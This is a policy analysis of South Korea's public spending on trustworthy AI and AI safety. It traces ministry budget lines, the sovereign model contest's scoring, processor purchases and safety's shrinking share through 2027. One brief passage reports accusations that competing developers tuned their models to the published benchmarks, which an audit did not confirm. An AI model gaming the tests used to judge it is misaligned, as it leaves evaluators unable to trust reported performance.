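The ministries listed projects worth 29.5 billion won that had started between 2017 and 2020. Of this, 18.5 billion was for explainability, or methods that show why a system reached a decision. Another 5 billion was for fairness, which meant finding and removing bias in data and algorithms. The remaining 6 billion was for robustness. One robustness project, on automatically finding security weaknesses in AI, was due to run from 2020 to 2027, which included the year of the cut.

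The ministries considered this technical base weak and planned to expand it. For 2022 to 2026 they set out two programmes whose budgets had passed a feasibility study:

- The programme on explainable AI would receive 45 billion won. Its researchers would develop tools that add explanations to systems built without them, in enough detail to resemble an expert's report. An AI loss adjuster, for example, would say how it had divided the blame for an accident and give its evidence.
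- The programme on fair AI would receive 20 billion won. Its researchers would build systems that work out possible sources of bias from laws and other rules, estimate the risk and choose a way to remove it.

A third programme, on defending AI against attacks that use sound, images and location data, was still in planning and had no budget.

Spread evenly, the two approved programmes would have cost 13 billion won a year, with 9 billion for explainability and 4 billion for fairness. Korea had been spending an average of about 3.7 billion won a year on explainability and 1.3 billion on fairness. The government was therefore planning to more than double its support when the cut came in the third of the five years.

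The state was also paying for practical guidance. The science ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, published a manual for developers, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회, 2022). It came out of a ministry programme whose name means "building the foundations of AI trustworthiness".

Seoul National University also has a centre developing a way to assess whether AI systems are trustworthy under Korean law and social norms. Its first phase was due to run from 2022 to 2024, according to the university's *Our Research*. It is unclear who funds the centre, so the centre is weaker evidence of state support than the programmes are.

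### A zero that probably reflects a missing label

The ministry's safety and trust line, by contrast, was zero in 2023, according to 박. Taken literally, that figure would mean that the cut could not have hurt the field, because researchers had no state funding to lose and gained some in 2024, when funding for other research fell.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the government's approved programmes on explainable AI and fair AI, which had five-year budgets that included 2023. Even if the ministry had paid only a tenth of the planned annual average, the two programmes would have received 1.3 billion won that year. The government could have cancelled both before 2023, but there is no sign that it did.

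The ministry much more likely paid for the work under other headings. Its description of the safety and trust line does not mention explainability, which the 2021 strategy treated as a core element of trustworthy AI. An official who sorted programmes by that description could reasonably have put the explainable AI programme under model development.

Robustness research could have been counted in yet another category. According to 정 (2026), in *[데스크칼럼] 한쪽으로 치우친 과기정통부의 추*, a newspaper column, the ministry counts AI security, meaning protection against hacking and other outside attacks, separately from safety and trust. The 2021 strategy treated attacks on AI systems as a problem of robustness, and therefore of trustworthiness, so the same project could count as trustworthy AI in 2021 and as security in 2026.

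Anyone searching the budget for programmes with "safety" or "trust" in their titles would miss some research on trustworthy AI. In 2024 the government offered 4 billion won over four years, with 1 billion in the first, for a system that detects deepfakes and keeps improving itself. The call for proposals, *2024년도 실감콘텐츠핵심기술개발사업(한계도전R&D프로젝트) 신규 RFP*, lists the grant in a programme for "immersive content" technology, next to projects on low-power chips, brain–computer interfaces and drug detection.

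The zero may still be partly accurate, because the ministry may have had no separate budget for testing advanced models or red-teaming in 2023, when few governments did. Some of the money in the 2024 line was probably new, since the state awarded the deepfake and ethics grants that year and opened the AI Safety Institute in November. But the line's first appearance does not show that total funding for trustworthy AI rose in 2024, because the ministry could have started funding safety evaluation while spending less on explainability research.

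### What happened to the programmes from 2023 to 2025

The table shows the available figures. The amounts for explainable and fair AI are averages from the 2021 plan, and the government may have paid quite different amounts.

| Funding, in billion won | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI programme, planned average | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fair AI programme, planned average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
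| All AI research at government institutes | 95.2 | 68.4 (proposed) | No figure |
| New deepfake detection grant | None | 1 | No figure |
| Core AI safety technology at IITP | No figure | No figure | 7.95 |

By a rough calculation, the grant programmes for explainable and fair AI would have lost about 1 billion won in 2024 if the government cut them by 8%, in line with the science ministry's whole research budget. They would have lost about 3.7 billion if it cut them by 28%, as it planned to do with AI research at its institutes. They may have lost nothing, because the government was increasing its spending on strategic technologies. Even 3.7 billion won is tiny compared with the national cut, but it could pay for several small research groups.

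The wider AI budget is a poor guide to which of these happened. The government's 2024 proposal raised spending on AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and digital platforms by 22.2%, to 4.4 trillion won, with 1.2 trillion to help companies develop AI technology and services. The science ministry also planned to spend about 770 billion won on bringing AI into daily life, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces 2024 Work Plan*. A government can increase such spending while cutting AI research at its laboratories, and the institutes' figures suggest South Korea's government intended to do both.

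At least one setback in these years was unrelated to the cut. The ministry had planned to start a large programme on core AI technology in 2023, but merged it into a 480 billion won project that would begin in 2025. Daum News' *S. Korea to invest $364 mn in AI-driven tech projects* reported this before Yoon gave his order. Researchers who had hoped to apply in 2023 faced a two-year gap.

Funding recovered in 2025, though not necessarily for the researchers affected by the 2024 cut. IITP's budget for digital research rose by 12.9% to 1.32 trillion won, which implies about 1.17 trillion in 2024. The government also allocated 7.95 billion won for core AI safety technology to reduce the "existential and potential risks" of advanced and autonomous systems, according to The Korea Times' *IITP kicks off 2025 ICT R&D projects for AI, digital transformation*.

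This was a clear commitment to AI safety, but it addressed a different problem from the 2021 programmes. A group that studies bias in credit scoring could not easily compete for a grant on controlling autonomous systems. The new money could therefore have increased total spending on trustworthy AI without undoing the cut's damage.

Project accounts could show how large that damage was. ETRI's laboratory reports list the state's contribution to a project by year. For example, its 2021 report on self-improving AI shows that the project received 9.3 billion won in 2020 and 9.6 billion in 2021, all of it direct state funding. The project was due to run until 2025, so its later accounts should show whether that funding fell in 2024. The explainable and fair AI grants, which are due to end in 2026, could be checked in the same way.

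## Where the AI money went from 2025 to 2027

Computing accounts for the largest share of the growth in the science ministry's AI budget. In the 2027 plan, processors make up about 41% of the increase over 2026 and training data another 18%. The published scoring for the sovereign model programme has no category for safety. The ministry has split the 4.7 trillion won for its planned frontier model between processors, data and staff, with no separate sum for safety testing.

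### The totals, year by year

| Budget | Government AI budget (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| 2025, original | 3.3 |
| 2025, with supplementary money | 5.7 |
| 2026, proposed | 10.1 |
| 2026, enacted | 9.9 |
| 2027, proposed | about 16.5 |

비즈한국 reported that the enacted 2026 AI budget was triple the original 2025 one. Part of that increase came during 2025, when the government added a lot of AI money. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025), the 2026 proposal was 4.5 trillion won above the enlarged 2025 budget, which puts that budget at about 5.7 trillion won. Compared with the enlarged budget, AI spending grew by about 76% in 2026. The Assembly had cut only 206 billion won, or 2%, from the 2026 proposal after opposition parties objected to some projects.

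The 2027 total, estimated from the science ministry's share, implies growth of about two-thirds over the enacted 2026 budget.

Officials more often quote 21.3 trillion won for 2027, but this covers both AI and the three megaprojects in semiconductors, physical AI and data centres. Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*, reports that this is 97.2% more than in 2026, so the same programmes must have received about 10.8 trillion won that year. That figure is easy to confuse with the 2026 budget for AI alone, which was 9.9 trillion won. Comparing 21.3 trillion with 9.9 trillion would give growth of 114%, far more than AI spending alone is due to grow.

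*Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (Financial News, 2026) lists much of the package. The package includes a 2.6 trillion won account for semiconductors and about 1.8 trillion for electricity, water and industrial land. The power company KEPCO gets 500 billion won in new capital, and the state water company gets 250 billion. Without the semiconductor account and these utilities, the package comes to about 16.9 trillion won, close to the 16.5 trillion estimate for AI. The match is only rough, because some items may overlap and AI chips could count as either AI or semiconductors.

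### The vote of 2 December 2026

The National Assembly left the total for AI almost unchanged. It gave the science ministry 29.73 trillion won for 2027, 81.5 billion more than the government had proposed, and kept the ministry's AI budget at 9.4 trillion, according to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026). The ministry now puts the budget for processors, data and AI specialists at 4.6 trillion won, while the items in the proposal add up to 4.675 trillion. The difference is probably rounding, because Park Jeong-ha already used the lower figure at the October audit.

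The parties disagreed mainly over a new Future Response Fund. They agreed to create it but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, as 박 (2026) reported in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The science ministry will get 8.3 trillion won from the fund for new growth industries and for training scientists and AI specialists.

Lawmakers' complaints in October about safety did not shrink the AI budget or visibly change how it was divided. They could still have led to small shifts within it. The safety and trust line is so small that even doubling it would barely change the published totals.

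### What the money is for

In the original 2025 budget, about half of the government's AI money was for developing technology and 8% was for infrastructure and research facilities. In 2026, the share for technology development fell to about 30%, although the amount nearly doubled to around 3 trillion won. The share for infrastructure rose to 25%, or about 2.5 trillion won. Another 2.6 trillion won was for bringing AI into industry and public services, and 1.4 trillion was for training people.

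Government money for AI infrastructure rose by roughly 50% in 2026. 비즈한국 describes the 2026 amount as ten times the 2025 amount, but that comparison leaves out a 1.46 trillion won processor purchase that the government paid for in 2025 after passing a supplementary budget. Adding that purchase to the original infrastructure budget gives about 1.7 trillion won for 2025.

The science ministry's own AI budget shows where the next increase is going. The table uses the 2027 proposal figures from 장 (2026), *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*.

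| Science ministry AI spending, in billion won | 2026 | 2027 proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier models and technology | 2,615 | 5,594 | +114% |
| AI services and use | 1,207 | 1,861 | +54% |
| Training, public access and international cooperation | 974 | 1,171 | +20% |
| Three megaprojects (ministry's part) | 298 | 796 | +167% |
| Total | 5,094 | 9,421 | +85% |

Most of the money for models and technology goes to processors, whose budget rises from 2.08 trillion won to 3.85 trillion. The budget for training data grows much faster, from 30 billion won to 800 billion. 강 (2026), in *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*, reports that this should pay for a trillion tokens (the word fragments a language model learns from). That is about 0.8 won per token, or roughly $600 per million. The ministry is presumably planning to license material or pay experts to write it, because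 text collected from the open web costs far less.

The ministry also plans smaller increases for research. Spending on AI safety technology would rise from 7.9 billion won to 15.2 billion, and spending on a programme for more ambitious, human-oriented AI from 7 billion to 16 billion. Larger sums would go to new cyber security projects, including 55 billion won for an "AI cyber shield dome" and 70 billion to help small companies deal with AI-aided threats.

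The largest new item among AI services is "AI for Everyone", a free public chatbot that consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run. Its budget of 250 billion won includes rent for about 2,000 Nvidia B200 processors. A ministry official said this would be enough for ten million users a day, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Funding for regional AI research in four parts of the country would grow by 89%, to 334.5 billion won, for uses such as robotics, energy and precision manufacturing.

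Spending on AI-focused universities would rise from 118 billion won to 185 billion, and their number from 18 to 67. The average per university would fall from about 6.6 billion won to 2.8 billion. Some of the new ones may join partway through the year, but the plan seems designed to reach many campuses rather than build up a few.

### Three rounds of processor purchases

In July 2025 the science ministry announced that it would spend 1.46 trillion won on about 13,000 processors. Three Korean cloud companies would operate them, with NHN Cloud running 7,656, Naver Cloud 3,056 and Kakao 2,424. The state would get to use about 10,500, and the companies would keep the rest for themselves. These figures come from *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

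Universities, research institutes and companies can apply through a common website for time on the state's share of the processors. The ministry and the operators judge applications by their quality and by national priorities, including the sovereign model programme. They can also reassign unused processors.

For 2026 the government planned to buy another 15,000 processors for 2.08 trillion won. The purchase would let it reach its target of 35,000 early, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI*. The 2027 budget includes 3.85 trillion won, which some reports round to 3.9 trillion, for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin processors.

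The price per processor rises from about 112 million won in 2025 to 139 million in 2026 and 385 million in 2027. Newer processors are more powerful, and the sums probably also cover servers and networking, so the number of processors is a poor measure of how much computing power the state gets.

The Vera Rubin processors are for the frontier model. Until they are ready, the government plans to use 7,000 processors it already has and then 8,000 leased ones. If some of these would otherwise have been available to universities, the frontier project could make it harder for academics to get computing time. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to publish its allocation rules early and reserve processors for university laboratories and small companies (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Such a reserve would also matter for safety research,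 because groups that test large models need computing power but seldom have the money to rent it.

### The sovereign model contest

In the sovereign model programme, companies compete using computing power provided by the state, and the ministry periodically eliminates the weakest. The ministry selected five companies in 2025. It told the president in December that the companies would release a first model as open source, with the aim of raising it into the world's top ten, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025).

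By the second evaluation, in August 2026, three of the original companies remained: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. A fourth team, Motif Technologies, had joined through an extra call for applicants, as 정 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*.

The ministry scored the teams out of 100:

- Benchmarks counted for 40 points. Of these, 25 depended on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and 15 on a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body.
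- Expert reviewers gave up to 35 points.
- Users gave up to 25 points, including 10 from members of the public. About 1,400 people applied to take part, and 185 completed the evaluation.

서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, reports that Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. LG had led the benchmark part of the first evaluation. The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August despite its lead on the index, because reviewers rated its model lower for usability.

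The gaps between the first and fourth teams were small: four points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert scores and five on user scores. No team led in every part of the evaluation. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said that no single part had been decisive and declined to give the teams' individual scores. This account comes from 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

Some critics had accused competitors of tuning their models to the published tests. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis looked for signs that models had memorised answers and found no proof, so the ministry did not adjust the scores.

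The three remaining teams get processors for the second half of 2026. The ministry values these at around 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion in total, based on the cost of renting them for six months. The third evaluation is due in early 2027. *"전 국민 무료" 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니* (윤, 2026) puts the whole programme at 530 billion won.

The government has budgeted 4.7 trillion won in 2027 for a planned frontier model, nearly nine times the reported cost of the sovereign programme. It wants the model to be on a par with the best in the world. One reason for a separate project is that the sovereign programme's contest spreads processors across several companies and takes a long time to produce a winner. In September the ministry was still considering how to link the two projects. By late October Bae was planning a separate competition for the frontier work, so winning the current contest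 does not guarantee a company a place in the larger project.

### Are safety checks built into these programmes?

The small budget line for safety and trust would matter less if the state required thorough safety testing of the models it pays for. The published rules contain no such requirement, though they would allow one.

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests covering professional tasks, tool use in a bank, command-line work, scientific coding, very hard general questions, graduate-level science, physics, factual knowledge and long documents. The factual knowledge test also checks for made-up answers, which is part of trustworthiness in the broad sense. The index doesn't test whether a model will help someone plan a cyberattack or whether an agent will stay within its instructions when nobody is watching.

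NIA's benchmark might include some safety questions, but it is worth only 15 points, so safety could make up at most 15% of the total score through benchmarks, and probably much less. The experts might also have considered safety, but the ministry explained the result in terms of technical ability and usability.

The computing allocation has no published safety condition either. The OECD entry describes how recipients are chosen, based on proposals and project priorities, but does not mention a test that a model must pass before its developer gets more processors. The ministry could easily have added such a test to the contest, because it already decides every few months which teams keep their computing.

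The AI Safety Institute would be an obvious choice to run such tests. It is building a national system for evaluating AI safety, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The same article describes Selectstar, a private company that tests businesses' AI services and tries to make them fail. But the institute has no part in the published scoring, and with six people testing models, it might struggle to examine three large models thoroughly between rounds.

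The ministry's agreements with the companies may contain safety terms that the scoring leaves out. The developers have good commercial reasons to test their models, especially if millions of people will use them through a free public chatbot. But a company testing its own model during a contest has less reason to look for serious problems than an outside evaluator does, and the public has no way to compare the results.

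The frontier project's budget does not set aside money for safety. It allocates 3.85 trillion won for processors, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for specialists, a total of 4.675 trillion, or nearly all of the project's 4.7 trillion. The developer could still use some of the processors and staff for safety work. At the purchase price, 1% of the processors would be worth 38.5 billion won, more than the ministry's whole safety and trust budget line for 2027. The processors should last several years, so the value in any one year would be lower, but requiring the developer to use a small share of them for safety could still add a lot to Korea's safety effort.

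There is still time to set one, because Ryu said after the August result that the ministry would settle the details of the third evaluation with the three companies. Most public advice so far has been about other things. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, academics and an industry executive recommend more varied benchmarks, clearer measures of usability and support for eliminated teams. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggests measuring response times, running costs and how well a model works with other tools. Choi Byoung-ho of Korea University comes closest to safety by asking for a model that meets Korean needs for security as well as language and culture.

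The teams' plans have a similar emphasis. After the August result, LG said it would develop its model into a frontier-level expert AI that at least matches rivals of the same size, SK Telecom said it would spread its model through industry and daily life, and Upstage said it would improve a model for the web portal Daum and add Asian languages (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). These short press statements are weak evidence about the teams' internal work, but they do suggest what the companies think the ministry will reward.

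### Criticism of the speed of spending

Large state projects in South Korea normally need a feasibility study before they get funding. The government exempted 20 new projects from this requirement for 2026, 14 of which concerned AI. The projects for AI-managed local power grids, models that carry out actions, and software that lets robots work together will each cost about 1 trillion won in total. A project for AI chips that run inside devices will cost 997 billion won.

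The government justified most of the exemptions by saying the projects were research. That can be a good reason, since the economic return on an uncertain experiment is hard to estimate. It is less convincing for a power grid, which could fail because of local opposition even if the technology works. The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses the budget for lawmakers, also objected that some projects went without review only because the budget classifies them under telecommunications, even though they are closer to support for industry or farming. It wanted the government to study them like any other large project.

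Critics also pointed to duplication. Ten ministries are running parts of AX-Sprint 300, a programme that helps companies bring AI products to market quickly. The planned products include mirrors that analyse skin and devices that interpret a newborn's cries. The budget office warned that the ministries manage the same kind of work separately and have not planned it in enough detail. It also found overlaps between the health ministry and the food and drug ministry in medical AI, and between the interior and science ministries in public data. The government had not yet set out how a proposed national institute for artificial general intelligence would be organised or how much funding it would need.

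President Lee Jae-myung defended the 2026 budget as the first of the AI era and as a strategic investment that took account of both growth and the state of public finances. This explains why he wanted to spend more but does not address the complaint about coordination. Overlap can be useful when ministries try different approaches to a hard problem. Here it more likely means that companies apply to several ministries for similar grants and reviewers have too little time to check the applications.

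The frontier project raised the same concern in 2026. On 18 August the science ministry said it was still discussing a new way to support a top-tier model, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"*. Two weeks later the cabinet approved a budget proposal with 4.7 trillion won for the project. A week after that, an official said the exact details were still undecided, as The Korea Herald reported in *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The government has reason to hurry because processors take time to obtain and a late model may be out of date. But safety requirements are easy to postpone when a project's rules aren't settled.

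Scientists worry that AI will draw money away from basic research. First Vice Science Minister Gu Hyuk-chae replied that basic research funding was still rising, from a base of around 3 trillion won, and that other large projects covered nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology, according to Money Today. The ministry's enacted budget does raise basic research funding, from 2.7 trillion won to 2.9 trillion, and funding for government institutes, from 2.6 trillion to 3.2 trillion. But basic research is growing by roughly 7%, while the ministry's AI budget is growing by 85%.

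Some AI researchers share the worry. Kim Kee-eung, a KAIST professor who heads a national AI research centre, said after the December vote that the larger AI budget might still leave too little for fundamental technology. Kim asked the government to pay attention to young researchers and students preparing for the future, as well as to catching up now. Park Jihwan of ThinkforBL complained more broadly about the balance of spending, saying that gaps caused by a shortage of money may be unavoidable but that the government should correct those caused by how it divides the money.

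## How much of the AI budget goes to safety

The science ministry plans to spend 27.4 billion won (about $20 million) on safety and trust in 2027, which is 0.3% of its AI budget. The share was about 0.4% in 2026 and probably above 1% in 2024. Adding the ministry's spending on AI security raises the 2027 share to about 2.5%, but most of that extra money protects companies and networks from hackers and does little to make AI systems themselves safer.

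### The October figures

Lee Ju-hee, the Democratic Party lawmaker who criticised the balance of the AI budget at the October audit, got the figures from the ministry and released them on 6 October 2026. 박 reported how the ministry would divide its proposed AI budget of 9.4308 trillion won:

- The performance and infrastructure line gets 6.149 trillion won, or 65.2%, for model development, computing and data.
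- The safety and trust line gets 27.4 billion won, or 0.3%, for safety evaluation and verification, red-teaming, deepfake response, and ethics and impact assessment.

These amounts give Lee Ju-hee's ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. The budget for performance and infrastructure grows by 116% in 2027, and the budget for safety and trust grows by 36%.

About 3.25 trillion won, or just over a third of the ministry's AI budget, falls into neither category. Much of it presumably pays for things like the public chatbot, AI-focused universities and help for companies that adopt AI. The ratio of 224 to 1 therefore excludes this money.

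박 describes the 9.43 trillion won as the ministry's budget, while 정, in a column on the same data, correctly calls it the AI budget. The ministry's whole budget is more than three times as large. The AI total is 9.7 billion won higher than the 9.4211 trillion the ministry announced in September, as 장 reported. That difference is more than a third of the safety and trust line, but far too small to affect the line's share of the budget.

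### The line from 2024 to 2026

The growth rates make it possible to work out the 2026 amounts:

- Safety and trust: 27.4 ÷ 1.36 = 20.15 billion won.
- Performance and infrastructure: 6,149 ÷ 2.16 = 2,847 billion won.
- Ratio: 2,847 ÷ 20.15 = 141 to 1.

Safety and trust received 0.40% of the ministry's 5.09 trillion won AI budget for 2026. In 2027, funding for safety and trust rises by about 7 billion won, but its share of the budget falls to 0.29%.

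The 2024 amount is less certain because only the ratio is available. According to 강, the ministry's AI budget that year was 1.14 trillion won. Performance and infrastructure took 56% of the AI budget in 2026 and 65% in the 2027 proposal. If their share was between half and two-thirds in 2024, the ratio of 36 to 1 implies that safety and trust received between 16 and 21 billion won. Safety and trust cannot have received more than 31 billion won, or the two lines together would exceed the whole AI budget.

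There is no ratio or growth rate to work from for 2025. IITP allocated 7.95 billion won to core AI safety technology that year, and the ministry budgeted almost the same amount, 7.9 billion won, for AI safety technology in 2026. This suggests the safety and trust budget line changed little between the two years. If it was also about 20 billion won in 2025, its share was about 0.6%.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 proposal |
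|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry AI budget (billion won) | 1,142 | 3,415 | 5,094 | 9,431 |
| Safety and trust (billion won) | 16–21 (estimate) | about 20 (guess) | 20 (derived) | 27.4 |
| Safety and trust as share of AI budget | 1.4–1.9% | about 0.6% | 0.40% | 0.29% |
| Performance and infrastructure per won of safety | 36 | No figure | 141 (derived) | 224 |

The 2025 budget in the table must include supplementary money, because it is larger than the original AI budget for the whole government that year.

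The conclusion that the share has fallen since 2024 does not depend much on the estimate. The 2024 share could have been as low as 0.4% only if performance and infrastructure made up just 14% or so of the ministry's AI budget. That is implausible, because the ministry was already funding model development and data.

Funding for AI safety may hardly have grown between 2024 and 2026, while the AI budget more than quadrupled. Lee Ju-hee's ratio worsened in those years mainly because the ministry spent much more on performance and infrastructure.

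The 2027 increase seems to come from a single item. 장 lists AI safety technology separately, with a budget that rises from 7.9 billion won to 15.2 billion. The 7.3 billion won increase almost exactly matches the growth of the whole safety and trust line. If the item belongs to that line, as its name suggests, the rest of it stays at about 12.2 billion won. The match could be a coincidence, because cuts and increases elsewhere in the line could cancel out. If not, the ministry is expanding research on safety technology while keeping funding for its other safety work flat, which is a small cut after inflation.

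### Which budget to compare it with

Lee Ju-hee used the ministry's AI budget as the denominator. Larger totals give lower shares:

| 2027 proposal | Total (trillion won) | Safety and trust line as share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry AI budget | 9.43 | 0.29% |
| Government AI budget | about 16.5 | 0.17% |
| AI and megaprojects package | 21.3 | 0.13% |

The estimate for the government rests on the 57% share that Money Today reported, and a separate figure supports it. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding in 2027 budget* that government AI funding will rise by 67%. That increase on the 9.9 trillion won enacted for 2026 also gives about 16.5 trillion won.

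The 0.17% understates the whole government's share because it compares one ministry's safety spending with every ministry's AI spending. Other ministries have about 7.1 trillion won for AI, and some of them probably check AI systems in their own fields. If a health agency tests a program that reads X-rays, for example, that is safety work, but its cost is not included in the 27.4 billion won. If the other ministries spent the same proportion on safety as the science ministry, the government would spend about 48 billion won in total, which would still be 0.29% of its AI spending.

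The 0.13% has the same problem, and the package it is measured against also includes a lot of spending that has little to do with AI systems. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI and proprietary model* (2026) lists 610.8 billion won for stabilising the electricity grid, which includes large storage batteries. That is 22 times the safety and trust line. There is no reason to expect the budget for AI evaluation to grow with spending on batteries.

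Comparing safety spending with AI research alone is more favourable to the government. Money Today reports that spending on AI research across all ministries will rise by 69% to 4.1 trillion won. The science ministry's spending on AI safety technology will rise by 92%, which takes it from 0.33% to 0.37% of the total. This comparison also leaves out safety research by other ministries and covers only one budget item, but it suggests that safety's share of AI research is not shrinking. Safety's share of the overall AI budget falls because of spending on other things, such as processors and data, and because the rest of the safety and trust line appears to be frozen.

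### What else could count as safety

The choice of numerator matters more, because the ministry plans to spend several times as much on AI security as on safety and trust. 장 lists four security items in the 2027 proposal:

- 70 billion won to help small and medium-sized companies respond to AI-aided threats (new).
- 55 billion won to develop an "AI cyber shield dome" (new).
- 50 billion won for a base for training cyber security AI (new).
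- 7.2 billion won for research on building security into AI systems, up from 3.6 billion.

According to 장 and Money Today, the 70 billion won pays for a service for smaller companies, but Financial News describes it as money to develop a Korean AI security model.

The service and the model are probably one item, because all three articles cover the proposal of 1 September and none lists both at that price. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* describes the ministry's plan as developing specialised security "models and services", so one programme could cover both.

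The totals also fit a single item better than two. 정 writes that safety and AI security together make up about 2.5% of the ministry's AI budget, or roughly 236 billion won. Subtracting the safety and trust line leaves about 208 billion for security. The four items add up to 182 billion, which leaves room for some smaller programmes. A second item of 70 billion would raise their sum to 252 billion, more than the security total.

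The check is inconclusive because the ministry could have put a security model under performance and infrastructure. Bae also spoke at the audit about a security model due in July 2027, as 안 and 서 reported in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"* (2026), but did not say which budget item would fund it.

The table adds the items one at a time, counting the 70 billion won once.

| What counts as safety | Billion won, 2027 | Share of ministry AI budget |
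|---|---|---|
| AI safety technology only | 15.2 | 0.16% |
| Safety and trust line | 27.4 | 0.29% |
| + building security into AI systems | 34.6 | 0.37% |
| + threat response for smaller companies | 104.6 | 1.1% |
| + cyber shield dome | 159.6 | 1.7% |
| + training base for cyber security AI | 209.6 | 2.2% |
| All safety and AI security, from 정's percentage | about 236 | 2.5% |

The research on building security into AI systems is the strongest candidate for inclusion. A model is not robust if an attacker can trick it into leaking data or ignoring its instructions, and 유 and colleagues treat robustness as part of safety even in the narrow, technical sense. The safety and trust line probably doesn't already include this research, because the research budget grows by 3.6 billion won and the increase in AI safety technology already accounts for all of the line's growth.

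The case for counting the threat response service and the cyber shield dome as safety spending is weaker. Both appear to protect ordinary companies and networks from attackers who use AI, which is safety in the broad sense that includes preparing for misuse. But neither would help the government judge whether a Korean model is safe to release, or help a developer stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions.

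The training base has the weakest case for being counted as safety spending. It would help developers build AI for cyber security, and better AI of this kind could help attackers as well as defenders. It makes more sense to count it as capability spending with a protective purpose.

On these grounds, the best estimate for safety work on the AI systems themselves is about 35 billion won, or 0.37% of the AI budget. Counting protection against misuse as well raises the figure to about 160 billion won, or 1.7%. The choice between these estimates affects comparisons with other countries and with Korea's own past spending. Unless the ministry ended similar programmes, the broader measure must have risen sharply in 2027, because three of the four security items are new. Lee Ju-hee's data would then show safety's share of the budget falling in the same year that the broader measure showed it rising.

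In the column, 정 describes AI safety as preparing for the risk that AI itself escapes control, a definition that would make the share smaller. Much of the ministry's safety and trust line does not fit it, since deepfakes are usually made by people who are in control of their tools. Counting only AI safety technology would give 0.16%, and even some of that research may concern other risks.

The ministry spent 366 billion won on information security in 2026, about 18 times the safety and trust budget line, according to 강. This money is outside the AI budget, so counting it as safety spending means adding it to the total too, which would bring the safety share for 2026 to about 7%. But most of this work would be necessary even without AI, so a share that includes it is a poor measure of whether the state is checking AI systems.

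Ratios can also mislead for information security, whose budget grew by 13% between 2024 and 2026 but fell from 28% of the size of the AI budget to 7% because the AI budget grew much faster. Critics have a better argument about the funding for responding to hacking, which fell slightly in 2026, from 79.5 billion won to 79.1 billion, after a year of serious attacks. According to a ZDNet Korea headline, the ministry said on the day of the audit that its budget for private-sector information security would rise by 44% in 2027.

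The safety and trust line includes deepfake response, but the ministry also funds deepfake work elsewhere. 서 reports that technology against deepfake crime comes under "balanced growth", an 854 billion won category outside the AI budget that also covers regional research, disasters and illegal drugs. This research belongs in a broad measure of safety because it deals with harm from the misuse of AI, but including it is unlikely to change the share much. The government's 2024 deepfake detection grant averaged 1 billion won a year. Adding one grant of that size would raise the share from 0.29% to 0.30%, and adding ten would raise it to 0.4%.

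The ministry's description of the budget line mentions verification but not certification, so the line may or may not cover the cost of certifying AI systems. State money for independent certification should count toward the safety total because it pays for someone other than the developer to check a system. Raising safety's share of the AI budget to 0.5% would take about 20 billion won more, which is nearly three-quarters of the existing line. The state would be unlikely to spend that much on certification if companies paid for their own certificates.

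**Safety work by model developers** could matter much more than deepfakes or certification. Even 1% of the performance and infrastructure money would be 61 billion won, more than twice the safety and trust line. Without a published requirement, though, any percentage would be a guess.

### Is the share a fair measure?

Processor spending is the main reason to distrust safety's share of the ministry's AI budget. Processors take up about 41% of that budget, and their cost has little to do with the cost of safety work. The average price per processor nearly triples in 2027. Evaluating whether a model will help plan a cyberattack requires skilled staff and good tests, and neither becomes more expensive because the developer bought better hardware. Larger models cost more to run, so the evaluator may need more computing, but far less than the developer used for training.

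Excluding the processor purchases raises safety's share of the 2027 AI budget from 0.29% to 0.49%. Spreading their cost over the five years the state will use them gives a share of about 0.43%.

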